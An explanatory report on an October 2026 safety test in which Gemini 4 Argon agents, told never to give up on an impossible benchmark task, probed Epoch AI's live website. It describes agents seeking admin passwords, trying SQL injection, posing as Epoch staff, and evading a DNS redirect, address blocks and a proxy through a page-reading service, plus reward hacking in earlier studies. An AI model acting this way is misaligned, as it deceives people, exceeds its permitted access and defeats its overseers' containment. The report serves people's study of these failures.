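# The October 2026 safety test in which Gemini 4 Argon agents attacked Epoch AI's website

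## Trajectory Labs, Epoch AI and Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, PBC, a company that tests AI systems, told a group of AI agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics questions that did not exist, and never to stop or give up. The agents, programs in which a language model acts on its own over many steps, ran on Gemini 4 Argon, a model Google had just launched. About 40 of them began probing the real website of Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, where they tried to obtain administrator passwords and posed as staff. Trajectory Labs then moved the experiment to a copy of the website, but some agents worked out that it was a copy and went back to the original. The company says it never told them to break into anything or impersonate anyone. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, there were three such events that month, and the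 agents accessed no private data. Much of the available detail comes from the press, above all from 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a story by the technology site IT Home that draws on Trajectory Labs' own report and appeared on the Chinese news portal ifeng. Tróia (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon tenta invadir site real durante testes de segurança*, gave Portuguese readers the same outline a day later.

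### Trajectory Labs

PBC stands for public benefit corporation, an American legal form for a company that may earn profits for its owners but whose charter also commits it to some public good. 凤凰网 describes Trajectory Labs only as an AI safety research company. A firm called Trajectory Labs has been posting job advertisements since at least the autumn of 2025, and these give more detail about the work.

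Trajectory Labs' *AI Red Teamer (Contract)*, a job advertisement that closed to applicants on 28 November 2025, described the firm as "a stealth AI security startup working with leading AI companies". (A stealth startup keeps quiet about its products and customers.) It offered $50 to $80 an hour for red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weak points. Epoch AI had not consented to the attack on its website. The contractors were to attack an unreleased product of a frontier lab, one of the few companies that build the most capable models. A later advertisement, *AI Red Teamer*, asked for people who had already jailbroken such models, that is, used prompts to get around their restrictions. Applicants had to jailbreak one in a game before a half-hour interview with the founders. Neither advertisement named a founder.

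Besides the attack work, Trajectory Labs builds reinforcement learning environments for the frontier labs. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. An environment is the artificial workplace where the model makes these attempts, such as a mock office system or a body of code, with a task and a grading program attached. Epoch AI had written about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to trick the grader instead of doing the work. The 18 people it interviewed at companies that make and use environments consistently raised this as a worry. Buyers in Trajectory Labs' market therefore already judged environments partly by how well they stood up to models that take forbidden shortcuts.

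By September 2026 the firm was recruiting in Berkeley, California. It was looking for a red teamer on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a jobs site for work on large global problems. The red teamer would also help build the infrastructure for safety and alignment evaluations. The firm also sought a head of evaluations, at a salary that a later listing on the board put at $200,000 to $400,000. That person would review tasks, transcripts and grades, mainly for tests of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. An AI wrote the board's summaries, so their exact wording is not reliable, but they show that the company was still looking for someone to take charge of the quality of its evaluations shortly before the October tests, or perhaps during them.

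None of these advertisements includes the suffix PBC, so identifying the start-up as the October tester is an inference, though a strong one. The name matches, and the start-up wanted people to build alignment evaluations, which fits the full title of Epoch AI's incident report, where the test is called a "third-party alignment evaluation". Effective Altruism's *AI Red Teamer* describes Trajectory Labs as hiring "for a stealth AI security startup", as though it were a recruiter for another company, but in its own advertisements Trajectory Labs calls itself the start-up.

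Two other organisations have similar names. One, also called Trajectory Labs, is a non-profit in downtown Toronto that has run a shared office and events programme for people in AI safety since 1 January 2025, with funding from Open Philanthropy. About 30 people work there. Its organisers listed a staff researcher at Epoch AI among the members when they announced the office, but this is not evidence of a link between Epoch AI and the Trajectory Labs that ran the October test.

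The other is Trajectory, without the "Labs", which had no part in the tests. It sells a platform for continual learning, which lets customers keep training their models on data from real use of their products. Ronak Malde, Arjun Karanam and Michael Elabd founded the company in 2026, according to a press release from its supplier Runloop. According to TrustList's *Trajectory raises $45M Series A for a self-serve post-training platform*, the venture capital firm Sequoia led an investment that valued the company at $300 million.

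### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI gathers data on the AI industry and publishes it for anyone to use. Its databases cover AI models, data centres, chip sales, leading companies and opinion polls on how people use AI. It also measures what models can do using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index tracks models over time using more than 40 benchmarks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has built a talk around the index, as a graph meant to represent all of AI progress.

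FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark, and Epoch AI has kept most of them unpublished. Each has a definite answer, typically a number or another exact mathematical object, which a program can check automatically. A leaked answer is unusually useful for cheating because it earns full marks without a proof.

Epoch AI has two reasons to guard the answers. Developers train language models on text from the web, and a model trained on a problem and its solution may simply recall them, in which case a high score measures memory. A model with a web browser could also look up a published answer during the test. Either way, the problem can no longer be used to test later models, and replacing it takes a specialist's time. A developer willing to cheat could also use the answers to raise its model's score and strengthen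 its claim to have the leading model in mathematics.

凤凰网 lists Epoch AI's evaluation logs, the records of past tests, among the things the agents tried to reach. Such logs may hold each question, the model's reply and the mark, so someone could find correct answers in them without the answer key. That made them a sensible target for agents seeking answers. But there was nothing to find, because Trajectory Labs had asked for the answers to questions that FrontierMath does not contain.

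Epoch AI also runs a companion benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Its questions were unsolved when Epoch AI chose them, so there was initially no answer key to steal.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Argon in two steps. On or about 30 September 2026, it gave access to selected cyber defenders, people who protect computer systems, through its Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026) reported the launch on 1 October in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. "Guardrail-free" means that these users could work without the restrictions that normally make a model refuse to help with attacks. A wider release followed later in October, on the 13th according to one press account.

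The order makes sense for a model that can find software vulnerabilities, because people can use the same discovery to fix a program or to break into it, and a head start gives defenders time to fix it first. Google announced with the launch that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

Google also measured the risk more formally in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The chapter on cyberattack covers how an attacker might use the model, Google's own assessment, and tests by outside organisations. The assessment uses critical capability levels, which are thresholds in Google's safety rules at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. The chapter also covers elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, because testing with too little effort would understate the danger.

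These measurements cover what Argon can do when someone asks for an attack or tries to get one out of it. They do not cover whether it will attack a website unasked. Much of what the agents did to Epoch AI took no rare technical skill, since anyone can write a message that claims to come from a member of staff. Google covered the model's inclinations in the report's alignment assessment, which has a section on cheating and overreach.

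Trajectory Labs reached Gemini 4 Argon through Google's API, the interface that outside programs use to call the model, and 凤凰网 reports that the API's protections were switched on. The October incident therefore did not involve the guardrail-free version. Google's safeguards include training the model to behave safely, running further checks while it is answering, and monitoring how customers use their accounts after launch. Trajectory Labs later conceded that it had relied too heavily on such protections and had added none of its own.

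### Agents, networks and misalignment

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. A programmer turns it into an agent by putting it in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The surrounding program sends the model a goal and a list of the tools, the model outputs an action, and the program carries out the action and sends back the result. The loop repeats until the model signals that it is finished or something outside stops it. An order never to stop rules out the first of these endings. Many agents can run at once on the same model, each with its own record of what it has done, but they have no information about one another unless they share a place to leave it.

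The October tests depended repeatedly on how a computer finds a website and how a tester can prevent it. A machine on the internet has an IP address, a number that works much like a telephone number. People prefer names, such as epoch.ai, so before a browser can open a site, it has to find the matching number in a directory called the Domain Name System, or DNS. This step is called a domain name lookup. A tester who controls the directory inside the test system can make it return a different number, so that the name leads to a copy of the site on the tester's own machine. But a program that already has the real number can bypass the directory and connect to the real site directly.

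A network proxy is a single machine that carries all traffic from the test system, allowing some connections and refusing others. It is a firmer barrier than an altered directory because an agent can't get around it just by knowing a site's numerical address. But the proxy may check only the immediate destination of a request, and some ordinary web services will fetch a page on a user's behalf. If the proxy allows connections to such a service, an agent can use it to reach a blocked site. Agents in the October tests got past both the altered directory and the proxy in these ways.

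A sandbox is a sealed-off place to run a program. The UK's AI Security Institute, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls it a "secure test environment". People sometimes use the word for systems that can still connect to the outside, but a sandbox in the strict sense has no internet connection, so there is no list of forbidden destinations for agents to get round. Trajectory Labs moved its agents into this kind of isolated environment only for the last round of tests. The agents that reached Epoch AI's live website had internet access from the start, so they had not escaped from a sandbox.

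Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. It differs from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm, and Google's safety report treats the two under separate headings. It also differs from incompetence, in which a model tries to do as it was told and fails. In the October tests, the aim came from the tester, who wanted the answers and would not let the agents give up. The agents themselves came up with the attempts on the passwords and the false identities. Any misalignment therefore lies in the means, and the order never to give up makes it harder to tell which means the tester had ruled out.

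## How the experiment was set up

Trajectory Labs wanted to see what Gemini agents do when their task is impossible and they have been ordered not to stop. According to 凤凰网, the researchers chose an impossible task on purpose, to find out whether the model would break through safety restrictions to finish it. On this account, the test examined what the model was inclined to do, not how good it was at breaking into websites.

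### The task and the prompt

The testers asked the agents for the "official" answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist. The word "official" steered the agents towards forbidden material, because official answers are in Epoch AI's key, which is mostly unpublished. An agent asked only for an answer could try to solve the problem itself. Even if the problems had been real, the agents would have had few proper ways to get the official answers. They could have searched for the small number of problems that Epoch AI has published, or they could have asked.

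GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, a story on the Polish news portal Interia, gives the most detail about the order to persist. The testers repeatedly told the agents NEVER to give up and NEVER to stop. The capitals were in the prompt, but the English wording may have been slightly different, since this is a translation of a translation. Trajectory Labs has stressed that it never told the agents to break in, but neither GeekWeek nor 凤凰网 mentions any rule about which methods were off limits.

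The best thing an agent could have done was to work out that the problems did not exist and say so. Stopping after that would have disobeyed the order. An agent that took the order literally could have kept checking public pages indefinitely, which would have been tedious and expensive but harmless. So the prompt did not force the agents to attack a website, though it did rule out the easiest honest option, which was to report the finding and stop.

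### The agents, their tools and their supervision

About 40 agents took part in the run that first reached Epoch AI. Only the tester, Trajectory Labs, can vouch for their all being Gemini 4 Argon. GeekWeek notes that Epoch AI did not independently verify which models were involved. Epoch AI would have struggled to do so, because a website's operator can see where a request comes from and what it asks for, but not which language model wrote it. Trajectory Labs has no obvious reason to misname the model, and its account with Google would show which one it used.

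The press accounts do not list the agents' tools, but the agents' later actions give a fair idea of them. The agents could send custom requests to web servers, look up network addresses and use a package cache (a store of downloaded software components). This suggests they had a command line with internet access, not just a search tool.

Giving the agents read-only access to the web would have been more cautious, but still not completely secure. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 472* that researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Those agents had a web-lookup task and were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write on it. They found a way to use their read access to gain write access.

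The order of events in 凤凰网's account suggests that nobody was watching the October agents as they worked, or at least nobody who was ready to step in. Epoch AI noticed the strange traffic on its website and set up a channel for the agents to write to. The agents used it for three hours, and Trajectory Labs got in touch only the next morning. A tester following the run live would have seen within minutes that the agents were working on somebody else's website. It is also possible that someone at Trajectory Labs did see this and let the run continue, which would be worse. 凤凰网 does not mention any automatic cut-off, such as a cap on requests to a single site.

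### What the built-in safeguards were for

The agents ran with Google's API protections switched on. In its safety report, Google evaluates its safeguards against misuse in two areas, cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). In each area, it assesses whether the safeguards catch the requests they are meant to catch and how well they resist jailbreaks.

Safeguards of this kind are designed to stop people who want help with something harmful. Trajectory Labs' prompt didn't ask for anything harmful, so a filter that checked only the prompt would have found an insistent request for mathematics answers.

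The model itself wrote the harmful part, many steps later. Google's servers handled that text, so checks on the model's output could in principle have caught the attack. But a single step is hard to judge, because a security tester who has the owner's permission sends much the same requests to a website as an attacker does, and nothing in the requests shows whether the owner agreed. Google's trusted access programme for cyber defenders is one way to address this problem, since it vets the person instead of the request.

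Google's report also has a section on AI control, divided into monitoring and prevention. AI control means limiting the damage a model can do, on the assumption that the model itself may misbehave regardless of what its user wants. That is much closer to the October problem. But when an outside company runs the agents, Google controls only the model's side of the system. The company decides which machines the agents can reach, who has to approve an action and when to shut the agents down.

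The result is more telling because the safeguards were on. The model had the same protections that a paying customer gets, so missing filters can't explain what the agents did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a comparable incident in its own cyber testing, but AISI's *Incident Report* says that the agents in that case had open internet access and that the testers had disabled some of the safety filters. The missing filters could explain much of what happened there. However, few paying customers would write a prompt like the one used in the October test.

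### Timeline

Only a few of the dates are firm. One comes from *Gemini*, the page on Google's model in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI systems. The page lists the affair as incident 1828 and dates it 20 October 2026, but doesn't specify which stage happened that day.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2026 | Google releases Gemini 4 Argon widely | GeekWeek |
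| 20 October, probably | About 40 agents probe the live website; Epoch AI notices and opens the agent hotline | AI Incident Database for the date, 凤凰网 for the events |
| The next morning | Trajectory Labs tells Epoch AI about the attacks, and the two agree to use a local copy | 凤凰网 |
| Later in October | Agents get from the local copy back to the live website, and find new routes as the testers block old ones | 凤凰网 |
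| By 2 November | Last round, in an isolated environment | 凤凰网, GeekWeek |
| 2 November | Trajectory Labs suspends all its safety tests | GeekWeek |

If the first attack was on 20 October, it came exactly a week after the model's general release and less than a fortnight before the suspension. The experiment may have begun a little before the attack, since earlier runs may not have affected anyone outside it. It probably did not begin before the release on 13 October, unless Trajectory Labs had early access to the model.

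Epoch AI counts three events in October but does not describe them in its summary. Two are easy to identify from the AI Incident Database, which describes the first attack on the live website and a later test in which agents got past an altered directory and reached the site again. 凤凰网's account includes two candidates for the third. After the agents first returned to the site, the testers blocked the address they were using, and the agents switched to another. The testers then changed the network proxy, and one agent fetched the pages through an outside web-reading service. The second candidate seems more likely because it followed a new restriction and used a new route, but this is a guess. The last round, in the isolated environment, cannot be one of the three if Epoch AI is counting contacts with its website.

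The sources also differ over the test with the local copy. The AI Incident Database calls it "unapproved", while 凤凰网 reports that the two organisations agreed to move to a copy. Both accounts could be true if Epoch AI agreed that the testers should leave the live website alone but did not approve any particular later experiment.

### Why testers set impossible tasks

Cheating is hard to count when a task has an honest solution. If a model passes 60% of a set of programming tasks, some of those passes are honest work and some may be tricks, and somebody has to read the records, which may run to thousands of steps, to tell them apart. When the tasks are impossible to solve honestly, every pass must come from cheating, so the pass rate is the cheating rate, and a computer can measure it without anyone reading the records.

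This number is a minimum, because it leaves out failed attempts to cheat. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, set up chess games for language models that show how much is left out. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the games. The researchers gave each model a command line and told it to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, so the model had almost no chance of winning honestly. But the game ran on the same computer as the agent, and a model that looked around could find the file that stored the board position and rewrite it to put Stockfish in a hopeless position.

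In the first version of the paper, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 45 of 122 games (37%). It won seven games that way, about 6% of the total, so counting only wins would have missed most of the cheating. DeepSeek's R1 also tried to cheat without any hint from the researchers. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The later version of the paper adds OpenAI's o3 and reports that reasoning models like o3 and R1 often cheat by default. In one game, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. The wording of the task did allow that reading, which is a common problem in tests where only common sense rules out the forbidden method.

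*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) dealt with that difficulty by making the rule explicit. It started from existing programming benchmarks, in which each task has a written description of what the code should do and a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the code does it. It then changed the tests to contradict the description. For example, if the description calls for a function that returns 4, the altered test might require 5. No code can satisfy both, so any agent that passes the tests must have departed from the description. Some agents edited the tests, while others used stranger methods, such as redefining equality so that every comparison came out true.

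OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark, built from real bug reports in open-source software. But the rates varied greatly with the set-up. On a set of simpler tasks, a stricter prompt that told the model not to work around faulty tests cut GPT-5's rate from more than 85% to 1%. Hiding the tests from the agents reduced cheating to almost nothing. Most relevant to the October test, the researchers also gave the agents the option to flag the problem for a human and stop. GPT-5's cheating rate then fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%.

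Trajectory Labs did the opposite, ordering the agents to persist and giving them no explicit way out. The main objection to this design is that such pressure may produce the conduct the test is supposed to detect. The test is still useful, because people do give agents impossible tasks by accident and do write prompts in capital letters. But a result obtained under one prompt reflects both the model and the prompt. To separate their effects, a tester would have to run the same task without the order to persist, then with an explicit way out, and then perhaps with a plain rule against breaking in. Neither 凤凰网 nor GeekWeek reports any such comparison.

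In both earlier experiments, an agent could cheat successfully and end the run. A chess agent that rewrote the board had won, and a coding agent that edited the tests had passed. In the October task, agents were looking for the answers to problems that didn't exist, so they couldn't succeed even by cheating, and *c* was zero as well as *h*. The testers therefore lost the automatic score that makes impossible tasks attractive, and had to read what the agents did and decide for themselves what counted as a violation. But they could see how far an agent would go, because no trick would complete the task. An agent that can't succeed and has been ordered never to stop is likely to escalate, so it was strange to run this test on an open internet connection.

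The forty agents also can't be treated as independent trials, because they turned out to share a place to leave messages. *Google descubre que su IA hace trampa al intentar resolver problemas matemáticos* (Miranda, 2026) reported on a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents working on mathematics problems learned to cheat among themselves. If something similar happened in October, the number of agents that broke the rules would depend both on how often an agent of this kind thinks of breaking them and on how quickly the idea spreads once one has.

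## Agents probe the live website and pose as staff

The first stage began with about 40 agents probing Epoch AI's live website. Probing means sending a site requests that an ordinary visitor would not send, to find pages, files or accounts that its owner meant to keep closed. According to 凤凰网, the agents were looking for administrators' login details, benchmark evaluation logs and other sensitive material.

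An agent that obtained a log could only have read it, but an administrator's account usually lets its holder change or delete pages as well as read unpublished ones. A successful login would therefore have given the agents far more power over the site than their task required. Logging in might not have led them to the answers even if the answers had existed, because Epoch AI has no need to keep an answer key on the machine that serves its public pages. Neither 凤凰网 nor GeekWeek describes how the agents tried to get the passwords. The agents may have guessed, looked for carelessly stored files or asked for them.

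Some agents also tried SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary text, such as a search term, hoping the site's database will run them. It is one of the oldest attacks on websites, and programmers have long defended against it by making the database treat whatever a visitor enters as text, not as commands.

Epoch AI's public pages probably offered little to attack in this way. Their code shows signs of Astro, a program that typically builds pages in advance, and Pagefind, a search tool that runs in the visitor's browser. A site built like this doesn't have to query a database each time someone opens a page or searches. Other parts of the site, such as the interactive data explorers, may work differently.

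Agents had tried the same attack on other websites. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic SQL injection attempt on an American government site and a second failed hacking attempt on Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency. The researchers found no case in which the agents obtained anything that was not already public. Those agents seem to have wanted public data, and they went to needless lengths to get it. The agents at Epoch AI wanted material its owner deliberately kept private, which is harder to excuse as clumsy use of a website.

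### The agent hotline

Epoch AI noticed the activity as it was happening. It opened the agent hotline, which let the agents write directly to its staff, instead of taking the usual step of blocking the addresses the activity came from. 凤凰网 reports that the hotline helped researchers understand what the agents were trying to do.

It was reasonable to want to know whose program was sending the requests and why, because a server's records often don't show this. Blocking the agents would have ended the chance to find out, and might not have kept them away for long, since agents later in the month found new routes when the testers closed old ones. But a hotline also invites more traffic from programs that are already misbehaving, and gives them one more thing to attack.

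Hugging Face, an AI company that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July, addressed agents directly before Epoch AI did. It put a note to them in the file websites use to tell security researchers how to report flaws. The note pointed agents to a public copy of a hacking benchmark and read, "Go get your high score there, no need to hack us." It gave them no way to answer. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced the note on his blog in September. A few days later, Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported on a new hotline that encouraged agents to inform on each other. Epoch AI may have got the idea from the hotline, but no published account connects the two.

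In 凤凰网's account, Epoch AI noticed the attack before Trajectory Labs told it about the attack the next morning. The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI saw from its own records that agents were probing the site, but didn't learn whose agents they were until the next morning. Epoch AI's summary of the incident doesn't give the order of events, so it can't be used to check this. It is also unclear how Epoch AI recognised the visitors as AI agents, though it must have done so before it built a hotline for them.

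If this explanation is right, the hotline did not identify the tester, or at least not before Trajectory Labs made contact itself. If an agent had written "I am working for Trajectory Labs on a test", that would have settled the question a night earlier. But the agents may not have known who was running them, since a tester does not need to put its name in the prompt.

### What the request count measures

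In the three hours after the hotline opened, the agents sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages. The averages below are calculated by assuming that exactly 40 agents took part and all were active throughout.

| | Requests | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Total in three hours | 36,411 | 487 |
| Overall rate | 3.4 a second | One every 22 seconds |
| Average per agent | 910 | 12 |
| Average interval for each agent | 12 seconds | 15 minutes |

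凤凰网 gives no breakdown by agent, so the averages could hide large differences. If ten agents had sent all the requests, each would have sent about 3,600, or one every three seconds. That pace would suggest that they had written small programs to send requests in bulk, which an agent with a command line can easily do.

It is also unclear where the requests were sent. 凤凰网 says the target was an interface that "researchers" had set up beforehand, but doesn't identify them. The interface was probably Epoch AI's, because the three hours are counted from the opening of the hotline, and Epoch AI, which opened it, is the organisation most likely to count from then. It could have been the hotline itself or a honeypot, a decoy built to attract attacks and record them. However, "researchers" elsewhere in the story usually means Trajectory Labs' staff, and if the interface was theirs, the figure might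 not describe traffic to Epoch AI.

On either reading, 36,411 is not the number of attacks on Epoch AI's website. It leaves out the probing that first made Epoch AI suspicious, and it may include thousands of harmless requests to something Epoch AI had provided for agents. If the interface was the hotline, the agents made about 75 requests for every message they sent. The other requests may have included checks for a reply, retries after errors, and attacks on the hotline itself, since a channel that accepts text from strangers is a natural place to try SQL injection. 凤凰网 mentions the injection attempts directly after the messages, but doesn't report where the agents aimed them or how many there were.

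The agents put little load on the website. Opening one web page can trigger dozens of requests for images, fonts and scripts, so 3.4 requests a second is roughly the traffic of a few people clicking through a site. Attacks meant to knock a website offline can reach millions of requests a second. The agents were persistent, but there is no evidence that they slowed the site for other visitors.

### False identities

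凤凰网 describes two kinds of deceptive messages. In one, the agents posed as real Epoch AI employees. In the other, they falsely claimed to be engineers to ask for information about the benchmark. The story doesn't reproduce any of the messages or specify whether the supposed engineers worked for Epoch AI.

Posing as a real employee is more serious than claiming to be an engineer. It exploits colleagues' trust in a particular person, and the agent first has to find a suitable name, though this would not have been difficult because Epoch AI's staff sign much of their published work. An agent's claim to be an engineer is just as false, but it is weaker evidence of a plan. Language models learn from human writing, in which requests for technical information often begin with the writer's job, so a model may produce such an opening without working out whom it will mislead.

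An agent in AISI's July test also posed as a person, opening a second account to endorse its own malicious code, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes.

It is unknown how many of the 487 messages were deceptive. 凤凰网 writes only that "some" were of the first kind and "others" of the second. DoNews, a Chinese technology site, calls all 487 disguised, but in a short item generated by a language model. The same item dates the tests to November and places attempts to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, within the three hours. 凤凰网 places those attempts at a later stage. The DoNews item looks like an overcompressed version of the same story, so it is poor evidence that all 487 messages were deceptive.

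The missing number matters because the hotline gave the agents an honest option. Trajectory Labs had not provided a way to report that the task was impossible, but for three hours any agent could write to the people who run FrontierMath, say it was an AI agent looking for the answer to a certain problem, and ask whether the problem existed, all without giving up on the task. If 470 agents' messages were honest questions like this and 17 contained lies, the incident would look quite different than if the proportions were reversed. Even a few lies would show that some agents chose to deceive when they could have asked openly.

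There is no report that the messages deceived anyone, and they probably didn't. Epoch AI had opened the hotline for agents, so its staff had good reason to assume that any message there came from an agent. A real employee who wanted benchmark data would have been very unlikely to ask for it there, and a suspicious colleague could have checked with the person named. The disguise might have been more likely to work if another AI system had been answering, but 凤凰网 describes the hotline as a line to the staff and doesn't mention any replies. The messages came every 22 seconds, too fast for one person to answer each as it arrived.

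### What the agents obtained

The agents obtained no private data, according to Epoch AI's summary, which covers all three October events. Private data here includes unpublished benchmark problems, their solutions and any private evaluation logs. The press accounts are consistent with this. GeekWeek's headline describes Gemini trying to steal data, and Tróia's describes it trying to break into a real site, but neither describes a successful theft or break-in. One agent did use stolen credentials at a later stage, on a deliberately weakened version of the website.

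Epoch AI is in the best position to know whether the agents obtained private data, because it can compare its server's records with what the site was supposed to make public. Outsiders cannot check those records, and Epoch AI, like any organisation that has been attacked, has an interest in reassuring people. But it published the incident under its own name when it could have kept quiet, and Trajectory Labs, which has the agents' side of the record, has not reported that they obtained any private data either. The agents may have failed because Epoch AI's defences held, or because there was no private data within reach.

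The remaining harm is mostly lost time. Epoch AI's staff had to notice the probing, set up the hotline, read the messages and work out whether anything had leaked, all for an experiment they had not agreed to join. The agents also wrote messages in some staff members' names. This could have done more damage if the agents had written to outsiders, who would have had less reason to doubt the messages, but the reported messages all went to Epoch AI.

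## Agents leave a copy of the website for the real one

The morning after the first attack, Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI agreed to move the tests from the live website to a local copy. Some agents recognised that it was a copy, though, and the testers had to block one route after another back to the live website.

### Why they chose a copy

凤凰网 reports the agreement but not the reasons for it. Epoch AI presumably wanted the agents off its servers. Trajectory Labs could have ended the experiment, but its task sent agents to Epoch AI for official answers, and a copy of the website let it keep the same task and prompt.

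A copy also made the agents easier to study. Only Epoch AI could see how the live website's server handled each request, but with a copy on its own machine, Trajectory Labs could record both the agents' requests and how the server handled them. The copy also let Trajectory Labs deliberately weaken at least one version of the site to see whether agents would exploit the flaw.

The copy was probably easy to make. Epoch AI's pages seem to be built in advance, and anyone can save such pages as ordinary files and serve them from another computer. The copy would then contain only public material, so an agent that broke into it would find none of Epoch AI's private information.

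Copying a real website was a problem because the agents could leave the copy for the original. If the testers had invented both the benchmark and the organisation behind it, there would have been no real website to go to. An agent with a search engine might soon have noticed that the organisation was invented, but agents also noticed that the website was a copy.

### The redirect

The testers altered the directory that the agents' machines used for domain name lookups so that epoch.ai led to the copy. According to 凤凰网, a redirect of this kind would normally prevent access to the live website. That is true for a program that accepts whatever address the directory returns, as a browser does, but an agent that doubts the directory can use one of the many public lookup services, which the testers didn't control. Some agents looked up the live website's numerical address and connected to it directly.

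It is unclear how the agents recognized the copy. One possible clue is its address. Local networks use reserved ranges of addresses, so a supposedly public website at one of them must be on a nearby machine. Another is its certificate, the digital document used to verify a website's identity. Testers can't normally get a genuine certificate for a domain name they don't own, so they have to issue their own and set the agents' machines to trust it. An agent that inspects the certificate can see who issued it. The copy may also have had broken parts, such as a data explorer that needed a server the testers hadn't copied.

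### The sequence of restrictions

| Restriction | Way round it | Agents involved | What they reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect from epoch.ai to the local copy | The live website's numerical address | "Some" | The live website |
| Block on the address in use | A different address | Number not given | The website's pages |
| Proxy that refused direct connections to Epoch AI | A third-party page-reading service | One | The website's content |

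The table follows 凤凰网's account, which doesn't date these steps. If the first attack was on 20 October, the two organisations agreed on the copy on the 21st. Epoch AI dates all three of its events to October, so the returns to the website that it counted happened within about ten days.

It is also unclear whether the same agents kept running under all three restrictions or the testers started new ones after each change. If the same agents carried on, they were unusually persistent. New agents would have had to find their own way out, unless earlier ones had left them instructions on the message board.

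At this stage the agents only used the internet connection that the testers had given them, although GeekWeek's *Gemini wymknął się spod kontroli. Badacze musieli zatrzymać testy*, the Polish story under its other headline, says they escaped from the test environment.

### Why blocking the address failed

After agents returned to the live website, the researchers blocked the IP address the agents were using to reach it, and the agents switched to another. A website often has several addresses. Its owner may spread visitors over more than one machine, and the internet uses two numbering systems, so the same machine can have an address in each. A tester who blocks only the address that appears in the logs leaves any others open.

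Blocking every address is hard because many websites rent space on large shared networks, where addresses can change without notice and thousands of unrelated sites may use the same one. If testers miss an address, the agents can still reach the real site, but blocking too many cuts the agents off from sites they are allowed to visit.

The block covered a single address, but the Chinese wording in 凤凰网 leaves some doubt about which one. It could have been the address the agents' requests came from. In that case, the block was probably on Epoch AI's side and the agents found another machine or service to send their requests from, which would have been more resourceful than trying a second address for the same website. But the sentence just before the one about the block describes agents looking up the live website's address, so the blocked address was more likely the website's.

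### Why the proxy failed

Trajectory Labs next set its network proxy to refuse direct connections to Epoch AI's website, but one agent got the pages through a page-reading service, which opens a page and sends back its text. Programmers often use such services to feed web pages to language models, which handle plain text more easily than a page's code.

The proxy had no rule blocking the service. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy can usually identify which site a program is contacting but not which page it requests. A tester can set up a proxy to decrypt the traffic and inspect the whole request, but then has to write rules that detect a forbidden address inside a request to a permitted site.

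Agents had used this kind of route before. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence that agents had used a web security service to get past restrictions and widen their internet access. The researchers traced complex use of this kind back to 6 March 2026 and linked at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. A week after that report, Cable and colleagues described agents sending requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can save a page on demand. Both reports came out in September, so this way around restrictions was public about three weeks before the first attack on Epoch AI.

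### How the testers could have noticed

凤凰网 doesn't explain how or when anyone noticed each return to the live website. The testers must have noticed the first return before they blocked the address, but noticing it could have taken them minutes or days.

A direct connection leaves traces in the tester's network logs, the website's logs and the record of what the agent did. A visit through the page reader is harder to spot. Epoch AI's server would have logged a visit from the page reader, which probably fetches pages for many other people too. The proxy would have logged a connection to the page reader and perhaps nothing more. Only the agent's record was certain to show both that it had used the page reader and which website it had requested. So the testers probably found this episode by reading that record, possibly after the run was over.

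### Forbidden and permitted destinations

The address block and the proxy rule both used denylists, which block listed destinations and leave everything else open. The redirect was weaker still, because it changed where one name led without blocking anything. After each change the agents still had general internet access, so they could look for another way to reach the same pages.

An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations, and the system refuses every other connection. If a tester forgets to put a destination on a denylist, an agent can get out through it, whereas an omission from an allowlist may stop an agent from downloading a program it needs, which the tester discovers when the agent complains or gets stuck. Few people drawing up a denylist for a mathematics test would think to include a Portuguese web archive, but an allowlist would block it by default.

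The list for the October test could have been very short. The agents needed the local copy and perhaps somewhere to download software. They also needed Gemini, but the surrounding program could have called Google from a separate machine, leaving the agents' own command line with no route to the internet.

An allowlist is only as safe as the services on it. An agent can read blocked pages through a permitted search engine that shows saved pages, or a translation site that opens any address. Even a store of software packages needs care, since the October agents used one as a message board. Still, a tester can examine three permitted services individually, which nobody can do for the whole internet.

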